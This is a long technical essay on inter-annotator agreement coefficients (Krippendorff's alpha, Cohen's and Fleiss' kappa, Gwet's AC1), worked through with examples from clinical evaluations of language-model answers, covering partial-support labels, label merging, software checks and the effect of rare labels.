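Fleiss' kappa extends pi to more than two annotators. Fleiss called it a kappa although it pools the labels as pi does, and Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much of the later confusion. A paper that reports "kappa" for three or more annotators may well mean Fleiss' version. On complete data, Fleiss' kappa is nearly the same as alpha. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, the true values of the two agreed to three decimal places.

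Alpha and Fleiss' kappa can differ more when labels are missing, even if the analyst keeps the incomplete units. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, recomputed the 12-unit example and obtained 0.743 for alpha and 0.761 for a version of Fleiss' kappa that allows missing labels. Most of the difference comes from the weighting. Gwet's version weights every unit equally when averaging agreement, while alpha gives more weight to units with more labels. The three incomplete units that remain in the calculation all happen to show perfect agreement, so equal weighting raises the average from 0.80 to 0.82.

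For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is the probability that a random label from the first annotator matches a random label from the second. Kappa therefore depends on which annotator gave which label, which the 200-pair table doesn't record. If the disagreements ran equally in both directions, kappa would be 0.632, the same as Scott's pi. If one annotator always gave the lower label, it would be 0.635.

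The gap between kappa and alpha is wider when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Suppose a strict clinician calls 40 of 100 statements non-factual, and a lenient one calls 10 of those 40 non-factual and the other 90 statements factual. They agree on 70 statements, which gives a kappa of 0.286 and an alpha of 0.204. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement accounts for the difference in strictness.

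Hayes and Krippendorff object to this feature of kappa. Artstein and Poesio think the objection is overstated. They point out that observed and expected agreement come from the same labels, so annotators who use the labels in different proportions also tend to agree less often. A kappa of 0.286 is too low to count as a reward for disagreeing. Artstein and Poesio think the choice of coefficient depends on what the analyst means by chance. Pi and alpha estimate how often arbitrary annotators would agree by chance, while Cohen's kappa estimates this for the particular annotators who produced the data.

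On that reading, alpha is the right choice for a rotating pool. When any of nine doctors may relabel any other's work, there is no fixed "first annotator" whose habits could enter the kappa calculation. An analyst could put the original labels in one column and the second labels in another, but each column would mix the habits of several people. Swapping the two labels in some pairs would then change kappa but not alpha.

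For a fixed pair of annotators the choice is less clear. If they use the labels in similar proportions and have labelled a few hundred units, alpha, pi and Cohen's kappa will almost coincide, and an argument about which to report is probably not worth having. If the figures differ noticeably, the annotators' label totals are more informative than any of the three. (Gwet's own AC1 defines chance differently again, and can be far from all of them when one label is rare.)

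### When every label is the same

Alpha is undefined if all the labels are identical. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had this problem with two other statistics in *MedCaseAgent*. They built a system that drafts case reports on patients with rare diseases, and compared a language model's ratings of the reports with clinicians' ratings. Five clinicians reviewed six cases each, which gave 30 pairs of ratings. A report failed the hallucination check if it contained any made-up content. In all 30 pairs, both the clinician and the model passed the report.

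Agreement was 100%, but Chu and colleagues marked weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation as not applicable because the ratings never varied. Alpha would be undefined for the same reason. All 60 labels are "pass", so observed disagreement is 0. Expected disagreement is also 0, because any two labels drawn from the 60 are the same, and alpha would be 1 − 0/0.

Although nobody disagreed, this does not justify an alpha of 1. Neither the clinicians nor the model ever reported a hallucination, so we can't tell from the ratings whether both would recognise one. The reports may have contained no errors, or both raters may have missed the same ones.

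If one rater had failed a single report and the other had passed it, there would be 59 passes and one fail, and alpha would be 1 − 59 × 1 / (59 × 1) = 0, with 97% agreement. If both had failed that report, alpha would be 1. Because one report can change alpha from undefined to 0 or 1, its value would be very uninformative here, and it is better to report the counts and say that alpha is undefined. Software should also treat alpha as undefined in this case. For example, medkit raises an error if there is only one label to compare.

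### Software, and how to check it

Few people will want to fill in the matrix by hand for 972 statements, and there are free programs for most needs:

- For Python, Castro's *Fast Krippendorff* (2017) installs under the name krippendorff. The release list in piwheels' *krippendorff* gives version 0.8.2, from November 2025, as the newest in September 2026. Castro warns that the number of different labels should be small, which is no problem with two or three.
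- For R, there is the package icr, which Staudt describes in *Compute Krippendorff's Alpha*. It also estimates the uncertainty of alpha.
- For SPSS and SAS, Hayes and Krippendorff wrote a macro called KALPHA.
- For people who don't program, Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, offer a web page that computes alpha in the user's browser without sending the data to a server.

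Whichever program a team uses, it should run the 12-unit example first. Each unit's labels can go into the four observers' cells in any order. The nominal alpha is 0.743. Krippendorff also reports 0.815 for the same data treated as ordinal and 0.849 for interval, so either result means that the program is using the wrong setting. It is easy to request ordinal alpha by mistake in KALPHA, because the sample command in Hayes and Krippendorff's article does so.

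Another common mistake is to enter missing labels as zeros, which the program may read as a sixth category. In the 12-unit example, alpha then falls to 0.577. K-Alpha Calculator uses "NA" for missing labels, and medkit uses Python's "None".

Correct intermediate figures can look wrong. Docs.rs' *evalica 0.4.1*, the documentation of another free program, shows a nominal alpha of 0.7434, with "observed" as 8 and "expected" as 31.18. The observed and expected values are totals from the coincidence matrix. Dividing them by the 40 labels gives disagreements of 0.200 and 0.779 and leaves alpha unchanged.

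The 200-pair example is a good second test because its alpha and pi differ slightly. A program that returns 0.632 instead of 0.633 is probably computing pi. Artstein and Poesio's survey has a similar example with 100 units, which is also a test case in NLTK, a Python library for language processing. For that example, pi is 0.7995 and the formula for nominal alpha gives 0.8005.

A result near zero for the 200 pairs most likely means that the table's rows and columns are swapped. K-Alpha Calculator expects one row per unit, while the example data in icr have one row per annotator. With the wrong layout, the program treats the two columns of labels as two units with 200 labels each. Both columns contain roughly the same mixture of none, partial and full, so there is about as much disagreement within each supposed unit as in the whole set.

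## Handling partial support: nominal, ordinal or merged labels

The annotators in the 200-pair example disagreed about 26 pairs. In four of them, one annotator found full support and the other found none, which is a serious disagreement. In ten, both found support and differed only over whether it was full or partial. The other 12 were splits between none and partial. The nominal alpha of 0.633 counts all 26 equally. An analyst who considers the disagreements between full and partial minor can take the order of the labels into account, or merge those two labels before computing alpha. Alpha for the same 200 pairs ranges from 0.633 to 0.789 depending on the method, so readers need to know which one a study used.

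### Distances between labels

The versions of alpha differ only in how far apart they place any two labels.

Interval alpha needs a score for each label. Suppose none scores 0, partial 0.5 and full 1. The distance between two labels is the squared gap between their scores, so a none/full disagreement counts 1, while a none/partial or partial/full disagreement counts 0.25. The analyst multiplies each count from the coincidence matrix by its distance:

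- observed: 12 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 9.5
- expected: 12,008 × 0.25 + 14,536 × 1 + 1,748 × 0.25 = 17,975
- alpha: 1 − 399 × 9.5 / 17,975 = 0.789

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would give the same result, because multiplying every distance by the same number changes both totals equally.

Ordinal alpha needs no scores. It defines the distance between two categories as the number of collected labels between them in the order, plus half of the labels in each of the two categories. From none to partial, that is half of the 316 "none" labels plus half of the 38 "partial" labels, or 177. From partial to full, it is 19 plus half of the "full" labels (23), or 42. From none to full, it is 158 + 38 + 23 = 219. The formula squares these distances, which gives an alpha of 0.783.

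Merging two labels sets the distance between them to zero. The table shows every version, with the distance between none and full set to 1 unless it is zero.

| Version | none/partial | partial/full | none/full | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.633 |
| Ordinal | 0.65 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.783 |
| Interval (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.789 |
| Partial and full merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.759 |
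| Partial and none merged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.657 |
| None and full merged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.362 |

Nobody would merge none and full in a real analysis, but the last row is useful for diagnosis.

Ordinal and interval alpha are almost equal here, but for different reasons. Ordinal alpha gives almost no weight to partial/full disagreements, and gives none/partial disagreements about two-thirds the weight of none/full ones, purely because "none" is so common. If the counts for none and full were swapped, ordinal alpha would place partial close to none instead. In a retrieval task, the number of "none" labels depends mostly on how well the search system works, which has no obvious bearing on how serious it is to confuse partial with full. Interval alpha seems the better choice for support labels because the analyst has to state the scores openly and they stay the same across datasets.

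Choosing the scores is still a matter of judgement. Giving partial support a score of 0 is the same as merging it with none, and giving it a score of 1 is the same as merging it with full. Between these extremes, alpha for the 200 pairs is 0.746 with a score of 0.25, 0.789 with 0.5 and 0.788 with 0.75. If the gaps between scores (0.5, 0.5 and 1) are not squared, alpha is 0.721 instead of 0.789. Artstein and Poesio suggest in their survey that weighted coefficients suit many labelling tasks better than unweighted ones, but warn that weighting makes the value even harder to interpret. An "ordinal" or "weighted" figure is hard to use unless the study also gives the weights.

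With only two labels, there is just one distance between them, and it cancels out of the formula, so every version of alpha gives the same value. The alpha of 0.512 for factuality therefore doesn't depend on which version is used. However, Kim and colleagues merged two categories in the definition itself by telling annotators to call a statement non-factual if it was either wrong or unverifiable. An analyst can merge labels after annotation, but can't separate categories that the annotators never recorded separately.

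### Which label causes the trouble

An analyst can also compute alpha for one label at a time by comparing it with everything else. With three labels, this is the same as merging the other two:

| Comparison | Labels on each side | Disagreements | Alpha | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against the rest | 316 and 84 | 16 | 0.759 | 47% |
| Full against the rest | 46 and 354 | 14 | 0.657 | 29% |
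| Partial against the rest | 38 and 362 | 22 | 0.362 | 24% |

Nominal alpha is an average of the three alphas, weighted by their shares of expected disagreement. This is because every disagreement involves two labels and so appears in exactly two of the three comparisons. The observed disagreements in the table add up to 52, twice the original 26, and the products of the counts on each side add up to 56,584, twice the original 28,292. Both totals double, so their ratio doesn't change, and 0.47 × 0.759 + 0.29 × 0.657 + 0.24 × 0.362 gives 0.633 again, apart from rounding.

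The breakdown is more informative than the average because it shows that these annotators agreed fairly well about whether a passage supported the statement at all, but poorly about which passages gave partial support. Their agreement on 87% of pairs doesn't show this, because they agreed on "partial" for only eight of the 200.

Annotators often agree least on a middle label, since they can confuse it with the label on either side. Kim and colleagues' training examples show how hard both boundaries can be to judge. One passage says that Purkinje fibres conduct signals faster than any other heart cells. It fully supports the statement that conduction is fastest there, but only partially supports a statement that ranks Purkinje fibres, atria, ventricles and the atrioventricular node by speed. Another passage says that the atrioventricular node delays the signal by about 0.09 seconds. This seems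 relevant to the ranking because it suggests that the node is slow, but the guidelines label it "no support" because it doesn't allow a comparison between the four structures.

In another example, a passage advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week, and the statement is that they should avoid sweets. Under the guidelines, this is again "no support" because limiting and avoiding are different advice, but a clinician could easily have chosen "partial".

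### When merging raises alpha

Whether a merge raises or lowers alpha depends on how often annotators confuse the two merged labels, compared with how often random pairing would put them together. Write O for the total observed disagreement and E for the total expected disagreement, so that alpha is 1 − O/E. Let o and e be the parts of those totals that come from the two labels in question. Merging them removes o from the top of the fraction and e from the bottom:

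new alpha = 1 − (O − o)/(E − e)

This is higher than the old alpha if o/e is greater than O/E. Since O/E is 1 − alpha, the condition is:

o/e > 1 − alpha

It works like any average, in that removing a part with more disagreement than average improves what is left. For the 200 pairs, 1 − alpha is 0.367, and the three possible merges compare as follows:

| Labels to merge | Pairs observed | Pairs expected by chance | Ratio | Alpha after merging |
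|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial and full | 10 | 4.4 | 2.28 | 0.759 |
| None and partial | 12 | 30.1 | 0.40 | 0.657 |
| None and full | 4 | 36.4 | 0.11 | 0.362 |

Partial and full labels are both uncommon, so randomly pairing all 400 labels would rarely put one of each together. The ratio of 2.28 therefore does not show that the annotators did worse than chance at telling partial from full support. A fairer test uses only the 34 pairs in which both annotators found some support. They agreed on 24 of these, and alpha for the 34 pairs alone is 0.386, which is poor but better than chance.

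O/E is an average of the ratios, so some ratios are above it and others below it unless they are all equal. By the condition above, with three or more labels there is nearly always one merge that raises alpha and another that lowers it. A rise after merging is therefore not evidence that the merge was sensible, and an analyst who tries several merges and keeps the one with the highest alpha will nearly always find an improvement.

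Merging partial and full support doesn't always help. Suppose that two other annotators label 200 pairs like this:

| Labels given | Pairs |
|---|---|
| both none | 150 |
| both partial | 18 |
| both full | 20 |
| one none, one partial | 8 |
| one none, one full | 4 |
| one partial, one full | 0 |

Nominal alpha is 0.837. These annotators never confuse partial with full support, so merging the two labels removes no disagreement. It does lower the disagreement expected by chance, because randomly paired labels would mismatch less often. Alpha therefore falls to 0.826 and no longer reflects how well the annotators distinguished partial from full support.

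This example is quite sensitive to small changes. If one of the 18 "both partial" pairs had been a partial/full split, nominal alpha would be 0.824, and merging the two labels would raise it slightly, to 0.826. When "none" is as common as here, merging partial and full increases alpha if there is almost any confusion between them.

### The merge in Kim and colleagues' study

Kim and colleagues merged full and partial support for retrieval and completeness because they thought that such uneven labels could make alpha unstable. The concern is reasonable, but merging may do little to address it. In the 200-pair example, merging raises alpha by 0.13 but reduces its standard error (how much alpha would vary from sample to sample) only from about 0.059 to 0.057. If partial labels were much rarer than in the example, nominal alpha would give them little weight anyway. Even after the merge, Kim and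 colleagues' interval for retrieval is more than 0.2 wide.

A higher alpha after merging may therefore mean only that the analyst has removed the hardest distinction in the task. The merged alpha for retrieval was 0.757, close to the 0.759 in the invented example, where annotators agreed poorly about partial support. We can't tell from the merged alpha whether the real annotators separated partial from full support any better.

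A better argument for the merge in the retrieval task is that it fits how the study used the labels. Partial support was enough to make a passage relevant, and Kim and colleagues also counted a must-have statement as covered if any of the 16 passages supported it at least partially. If one annotator chose "partial" and another "full" for the same pair, neither result would change, so this disagreement shouldn't lower the alpha that accompanies them. The team also used the relevance labels to train a filter that removes irrelevant passages, which only needs a yes-or-no output.

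Alpha still doesn't match the outcome measures exactly, because it describes pairs while they describe passages and statements. Two annotators can disagree about which must-have statement a passage supports and still agree that the passage is relevant. But a single doubtful "partial" among ten pairs is enough to make an otherwise useless passage relevant, so agreement about relevance could be higher or lower than 0.757. To measure it, an analyst would have to work out each annotator's verdict on every double-labelled passage and then compute alpha from those verdicts.

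The merge fits completeness much less well, because the full/partial distinction affects both of the ways Kim and colleagues report completeness. At the statement level, a response scores 1 for each must-have statement that it fully supports, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. At the response level, a single partially supported statement makes the response incomplete.

| Outcome measure | How partial support counts | Matching alpha | Value for the 200 pairs |
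|---|---|---|---|
| Passage relevance and coverage | as support | partial and full merged | 0.759 |
| Completeness by statement | as half | interval, scores 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.789 |
| Completeness by response | as a failure | partial and none merged | 0.657 |

The published 0.742 for completeness belongs in the first row, but the results reported with it belong in the second and third. In the invented example, this mismatch is harmless at the statement level because the merged value happens to be slightly lower than the interval value. It is more serious at the response level, where the merged value is 0.10 higher than the value that applies.

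Response-level completeness is very sensitive to the boundary between partial and full support. Suppose a response fully supports ten must-have statements, about the average per query, and a second clinician has a 5% chance of downgrading each one to "partial". If those decisions are independent, the chance that the second clinician would call the response incomplete is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kim and colleagues report that retrieval lowered GPT-4o's response-level completeness by 2.5 percentage points. That is a net change of five responses out of 200, which as few as five changed labels could produce or reverse.

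Uneven label frequencies are also a weaker reason for merging here. Mean completeness scores were around one half or higher, except in the retrieval runs of the smaller Llama model. A mean of one half requires that at least half of the must-have statements had some support, so no single label can have dominated as "none" did in retrieval.

The merge also complicates the comparison with factuality, where alpha was 0.512. It removed a difficult distinction from the completeness labels, while factuality had only two labels from the start. If merging raised alpha for completeness by as much as it does in the invented example, the three-label value would be about 0.61, and the gap would be less than half as large. That is only a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat the published gap as a measure of how much harder factuality is to judge.

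In their smaller dermatology evaluation, Kim and colleagues treated the middle label the opposite way. Two residents rated whether each proposed diagnosis was appropriate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and Kim and colleagues counted "maybe" as not appropriate in the results. They used unweighted Cohen's kappa, which on three labels treats a split between "maybe" and "no" as a full disagreement, even though both count as not appropriate in the results. Both treatments of the middle label are defensible, so a study should state which one it used.

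### Strict and lenient counting

The way a study counts partial support can affect its results even more than it affects alpha. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 language models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes, and required them to back each claim with an exact quote from a clinical guideline. One of the 14, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged whether the quotes from all the models fully supported, partially supported, did not support or contradicted each claim.

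A strict count includes only fully supported claims, and a lenient count also includes partially supported ones. The half-credit column in the table applies Kim and colleagues' completeness scoring to Zhang and colleagues' counts. All figures refer to claims with at least one genuine quote.

| Model | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
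| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 68.8% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores higher than the much larger Claude Opus 5 on the strict count but lower on the other two. Two other AI judges produced the same reversal. But Zhang and colleagues ran every model twice more, and their figures imply that Haiku's strict lead shrank from about six points to between three and four, and then to nothing. Opus led by more than 16 points on the lenient count each time.

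The comparison depends on the denominator too. Haiku had a genuine quote for only 56.5% of its claims, against 98.0% for Opus. If claims without a genuine quote count as failures, Opus also leads on the strict count, by 37.1% to 24.9%.

The lenient count is not much use for comparing the better models, since 11 of the 14 scored above 98%. The strict count separates them clearly, but it depends on the boundary that annotators find difficult. It also penalises some fairly small omissions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Opus wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, and the quote supported everything except the 12 weeks.

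In most of Opus's partial verdicts, the claim included a detail that the quote didn't contain. In 316 of 345 cases, another automated check found the missing detail in the guideline sections that Opus had read. A partial label in this study therefore usually meant that the model had quoted too little, and only occasionally that the claim went beyond the guideline. The strict count is more useful to a clinician who wants to verify an answer at a glance, and the lenient count to someone worried about invented medical advice.

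Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. The judge had labelled 30 of these claims fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. Zhang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for each comparison, both unweighted and with quadratic weights, which use squared distances, as interval alpha does.

| Comparison | Agreement | Unweighted kappa | Weighted kappa |
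|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and the judge | 91.4% | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| Annotator 2 and the judge | 88.6% | 0.810 | 0.834 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 91.4% | 0.853 | 0.858 |

Annotator 1 disagreed with the judge on six claims and with annotator 2 on six claims, but weighting raises kappa by 0.053 for annotator 1 and the judge and by only 0.005 for the two annotators. All six disagreements with the judge were between neighbouring labels. In one of the six between the annotators, one called the claim fully supported and the other put it in the "neither" group. Quadratic weights count that disagreement as much as four between neighbouring labels. With so few disagreements, a single extreme one can determine whether weighting makes a visible difference.

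Zhang and colleagues also published the full table of labels for each comparison, so readers can compute the other versions of alpha. For the two annotators, nominal alpha is 0.854. Merging partial with neither raises it to 0.887, but merging partial with full lowers it to 0.778. In the 200-pair example, by contrast, merging partial with full raises alpha most. Zhang and colleagues' sample contained 70 "full" labels, 55 "partial" and 15 "neither", so merging the two common labels leaves a split of 125 to 15. Because merging makes a label distribution more even when it combines rare labels but less even when it combines common ones, imbalanced labels are not in general a reason to merge partial with full.

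A judge that agrees well with people can still shift the strict rate by several points if it draws the line between partial and full support differently. Of the judge's 30 partial verdicts, annotator 1 considered four fully supported and annotator 2 considered five. If the same proportions held for the 399 partial verdicts on Claude Opus 5, its strict rate would be about 46% to 48% instead of 38%, while its lenient rate wouldn't change. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 30 claims by a mixture of models.

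Long claims make the problem worse, since they contain more details that a quote might not cover. Opus's strict rate was 59.3% for claims of fewer than 25 words and 28.1% for claims of 35 words or more. This suggests splitting statements until partial support becomes rare, instead of merging labels. The statement ranking the four heart structures contains three comparisons: Purkinje fibres with atria, atria with ventricles, and ventricles with the node. The Purkinje passage fully supports the first and doesn't support the other two at all, so clinicians who label them separately don't have to decide what "partial" means. They do have to label three units instead of one. Splitting also can't help when a single fact needs an inference that one clinician finds obvious and another doesn't.

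### The change in reported coverage

Coverage, the share of must-have statements that the 16 retrieved passages support, was 32.8% in the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper and 40.7% in the revision. Most of the increase came from the patients' questions, where coverage rose from 40.0% to 53.6%. For the exam questions, it rose only from 25.6% to 27.8%.

The team must have changed how it calculated coverage, because new labels can't explain the change in coverage. The revision has 20 fewer judgements than the first version, which is exactly what would result from dropping one must-have statement, with its 16 retrieval labels and four completeness labels. Dropping one statement out of 1,925 has almost no effect on coverage. Other results from the same labels hardly changed. Relevant passages made up 21.7% of the total in the first version and 21.8% in the revision, and the share of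 queries with no relevant passage was 31% in both.

The treatment of partial support may have changed between versions. The revision counts a partially supported statement as covered, whereas the results in the first version refer only to statements that the passages "supported". If the first calculation required full support, or gave half credit for partial support, coverage would rise in the revision. The share of relevant passages would stay the same if it had always included partial support.

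A change in averaging could produce the same pattern. An analyst can pool all the must-have statements, or calculate coverage for each query and then average across queries. The two methods give different results when queries with many must-have statements have worse coverage than queries with few. The change would not affect the share of relevant passages or the share of queries with no relevant passages, because every query has exactly 16 passages.

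The uneven rise casts some doubt on the first explanation. If full support was the original requirement, about 14% of must-have statements for patients' questions had partial support at best, compared with 2% for exam questions. This is possible, but exam explanations contain many compound statements, like the ranking of the heart structures, for which partial support seems a natural label. The treatment of partial labels could explain the change, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it did. Kim and colleagues have released the expert annotations for the 200 queries, so recomputing coverage both ways should settle the question.

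### A rule for partial labels

A team should decide how to treat partial support before computing alpha, and preferably before the second set of labels comes in. If a pilot shows that annotators can't separate partial from full support, the team can merge the two categories. But it should compute the final alpha from new labels, because a merge chosen to remove disagreements in the pilot labels will raise alpha more on those labels than on new ones.

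The handling of partial support should follow from the outcome measure. If partial support counts as support, the analyst merges it with full support, and if it counts as failure, with no support. If it gets half credit, interval alpha is suitable, using the same scores as the outcome measure. A study with several outcome measures may need several alphas. If it is unclear how a measure treats partial support, the measure probably needs a clearer definition.

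The report should give the three-label nominal alpha beside the merged or weighted one, so that readers can see how much merging or weighting changed the result. Ideally, it also includes the six counts of paired labels, from which readers can compute every version. For the 200 pairs, a sufficient report would be: "We counted partial support as support, as in our coverage measure. Alpha was 0.759 with partial and full merged and 0.633 with all three labels. The pairs were 150 none/none, 8 partial/partial, 16 full/full, 12 none/partial, 4 none/full and 10 partial/full."

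## Reading alpha when one label is rare

With partial and full support merged, the annotators in the 200-pair example disagreed on 16 pairs, or 8%, and their alpha was 0.759. About 21% of their labels were "supported". The same 8% disagreement would have given an alpha of 0.84 if half of the labels had been "supported", and 0.56 if only 10% had been.

Alpha changes because random pairing produces less disagreement when one label is rare. Let d be the share of units on which two annotators disagree. Let p be the rarer label's share of all the labels, which is its prevalence. Two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so with two possible labels and a reasonably large sample:

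alpha ≈ 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

| Prevalence of the rarer label | Disagreement expected by chance | Alpha at 8% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.420 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.320 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.16 |

A 70/30 split between labels hardly affects alpha. When the rarer label's prevalence is below about 20%, alpha drops quickly and each disagreement lowers it more. One more percentage point of disagreement lowers alpha by 0.02 when the labels are evenly split, by about 0.06 at a prevalence of 10%, and by about 0.11 at 5%.

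### The same clinicians with rarer errors

The table holds disagreement fixed, but it is more useful to hold the clinicians' skill fixed and vary the share of non-factual statements. In an earlier example, two clinicians each mislabelled 5% of statements. Their alpha was 0.81 when half of the statements were non-factual and 0.45 when 5% were.

To see where these values come from, let t be the true share of non-factual statements. Each clinician labels a non-factual statement "non-factual" with probability h (the hit rate, or sensitivity), and wrongly gives a factual statement the same label with probability f (the false-alarm rate, or one minus specificity). In the example, h is 0.95 and f is 0.05. If the two clinicians make their mistakes independently:

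- Each clinician's share of "non-factual" labels is p = th + (1 − t)f.
- Both clinicians choose "non-factual" for a share b = th² + (1 − t)f² of statements.
- They disagree when only one of them does, so d = 2(p − b).

Putting this d into the formula for alpha gives (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)), and the top of the fraction simplifies to t(1 − t)(h − f)². The result is:

alpha = t(1 − t)(h − f)² / (p(1 − p))

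When 5% of statements are non-factual, p is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and alpha is 0.0475 × 0.81 / 0.086, or about 0.45.

| Truly non-factual | Labelled non-factual | Agreement | Alpha | "Non-factual" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

Under these assumptions, alpha equals the squared correlation between one clinician's labels and the truth. A low alpha therefore means that the labels carry little information about which statements are non-factual, even though the clinicians are equally skilled in every row. The last column falls along with alpha. When only 1% of statements are non-factual, false alarms on the other 99% outnumber the correctly flagged errors, and five out of six "non-factual" labels are wrong. The clinicians would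 also report that 94.1% of statements are factual when the true figure is 99%.

A low alpha doesn't mean that the clinicians are careless. An alpha of 0.45 could come from clinicians who mislabel 5% of statements when few statements contain errors, or 17% when the labels are evenly split. Alpha alone can't distinguish these cases, so comparing alphas from two datasets is a poor way to compare the annotators unless the prevalence is similar.

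Independence is also a strong assumption, because any mistakes that the clinicians share raise alpha without making the labels more accurate.

### What 0.512 implies for the factuality labels

Kim and colleagues report an alpha of 0.512 for factuality but not the percent agreement. We can calculate it from alpha if we know how common "non-factual" labels were. It is reasonable to assume that they made up 5% to 15% of the labels on the 972 double-labelled statements, given the published rates for statements that cited a source. The lower half of that range seems more likely because GPT-4o, the more accurate model, wrote many of the statements. The figures below are inferences from alpha, not published results.

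| Labels that are "non-factual" | Agreement | Both non-factual | Split | Both factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 26 | 45 | 901 |
| 10% | 91.2% | 55 | 85 | 832 |
| 15% | 87.6% | 85 | 121 | 766 |

The doctors therefore probably agreed on 88% to 95% of statements, which sounds much better than an alpha of 0.512. Higher percent agreement can come with a lower chance-corrected coefficient, as another comparison in the same study shows. A medical student and GPT-4o each sorted 293 statements into must-have and optional ones. They agreed on 80.9%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.554. If 10% of the factuality labels were "non-factual", the doctors agreed about ten percentage points more often than the student and GPT-4o did, but their coefficient was slightly lower.

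The splits matter most for the "non-factual" labels. If one clinician has called a statement non-factual, the chance that a second clinician does too is 1 − d/(2p), which is the same as:

p + alpha × (1 − p)

Alpha can be read as the probability that the second clinician repeats the first one's label; otherwise, the second clinician draws a label at random from the pool. On this reading, a second clinician in Kim and colleagues' data would have confirmed a "non-factual" label 54% of the time if the prevalence of such labels is 5%, 56% if it is 10%, and 59% if it is 15%. A "factual" label would have been confirmed between 93% and 98% of the time.

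When a label is very rare, the p term in this expression is close to zero, so the chance of confirmation is close to alpha. Alpha then mostly measures agreement about the rare label. That is arguably what we want from a study of errors, but a reader who takes 0.512 to describe the typical label will be too pessimistic about the "factual" ones.

We can't tell from the same counts whether the doctors missed errors or saw errors that weren't there. Suppose that 10% of the labels are "non-factual" and the doctors' mistakes are independent. If the doctors never flagged a factual statement, about 18% of the statements are actually non-factual and each doctor caught 56% of them. If they never missed a non-factual statement, about 5% are actually non-factual and each doctor also flagged about 5% of the factual ones. In both cases, the two doctors would agree on "non-factual" for 55 statements and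 disagree on 85.

One published result fits the second account badly. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, the experts labelled only 2.9% of its statements non-factual, so they raised false alarms on at most about 3% of them. False alarms may have been more common on other statements, but missed errors probably account for a fair part of the disagreement.

The released annotations should give the exact prevalence, and the exact agreement as well if they include the second set of labels.

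### The dispute over high agreement and low alpha

*High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) calls it a paradox that raters can agree often and still have a low Cohen's kappa. The complaint has some merit, and it applies equally to alpha. If a developer reduces a model's error rate from 10% to 1%, the alpha for the clinicians in the example above falls from 0.61 to 0.14, although they are as careful as before.

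Critics of kappa have proposed two main replacements. In *Bias, Prevalence and Kappa*, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) introduced a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one half, as if both labels were equally common. With two labels, it equals twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to percent agreement. The clinicians who agree on 90.5% of statements score 0.81 at every prevalence.

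Gwet's AC1 assumes that annotators guess on some units and know the answer on the rest, and that only the guesses can produce chance agreement. It estimates the share of guessed units as 4p(1 − p) and assumes that guesses match half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). In the 5% case, this is 0.172, and AC1 is (0.905 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172), or about 0.89.

But 2p(1 − p) is exactly the amount of disagreement that alpha expects by chance. For two labels, the three statistics differ only in what they divide the observed disagreement by:

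| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)) |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 1 − d / 0.5 |
| AC1 | 1 − d / (1 − 2p(1 − p)) |

Alpha and AC1 coincide when the labels are evenly split. As one label becomes rarer, alpha's denominator shrinks towards 0 while AC1's grows towards 1, so AC1 approaches plain percent agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) make the same point about kappa in *Gwet's AC1 Is Not a Substitute for Cohen's Kappa*. For a fixed rate of agreement, imbalance lowers kappa and raises AC1, so a reader can't judge one by standards meant for the other. AC2 is a weighted version of AC1, so the AC2 of 0.866 for the Dutch discharge summaries isn't comparable with an alpha of 0.866.

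Krippendorff argues that data with almost no variation can't show whether annotators can tell the labels apart. On this view, a low alpha reflects a lack of evidence and isn't paradoxical.

We can test this directly in the 5% case by comparing the careful clinicians with two others who don't read the statements, but know that errors are uncommon and label a random 5% of statements "non-factual".

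| | Careful pair | Guessing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Alpha | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second clinician confirms "non-factual" | 50% | 5% |
| Second clinician confirms "factual" | 95% | 95% |

Prevalence-adjusted kappa can't distinguish the two pairs, and AC1 is slightly higher for the pair that guesses. AC1 does correct for guessing by coin toss, so two clinicians who guessed that way would get an AC1 of about 0. But that kind of guessing is less realistic, because a tired clinician halfway through 2,600 statements is more likely to mark everything as factual.

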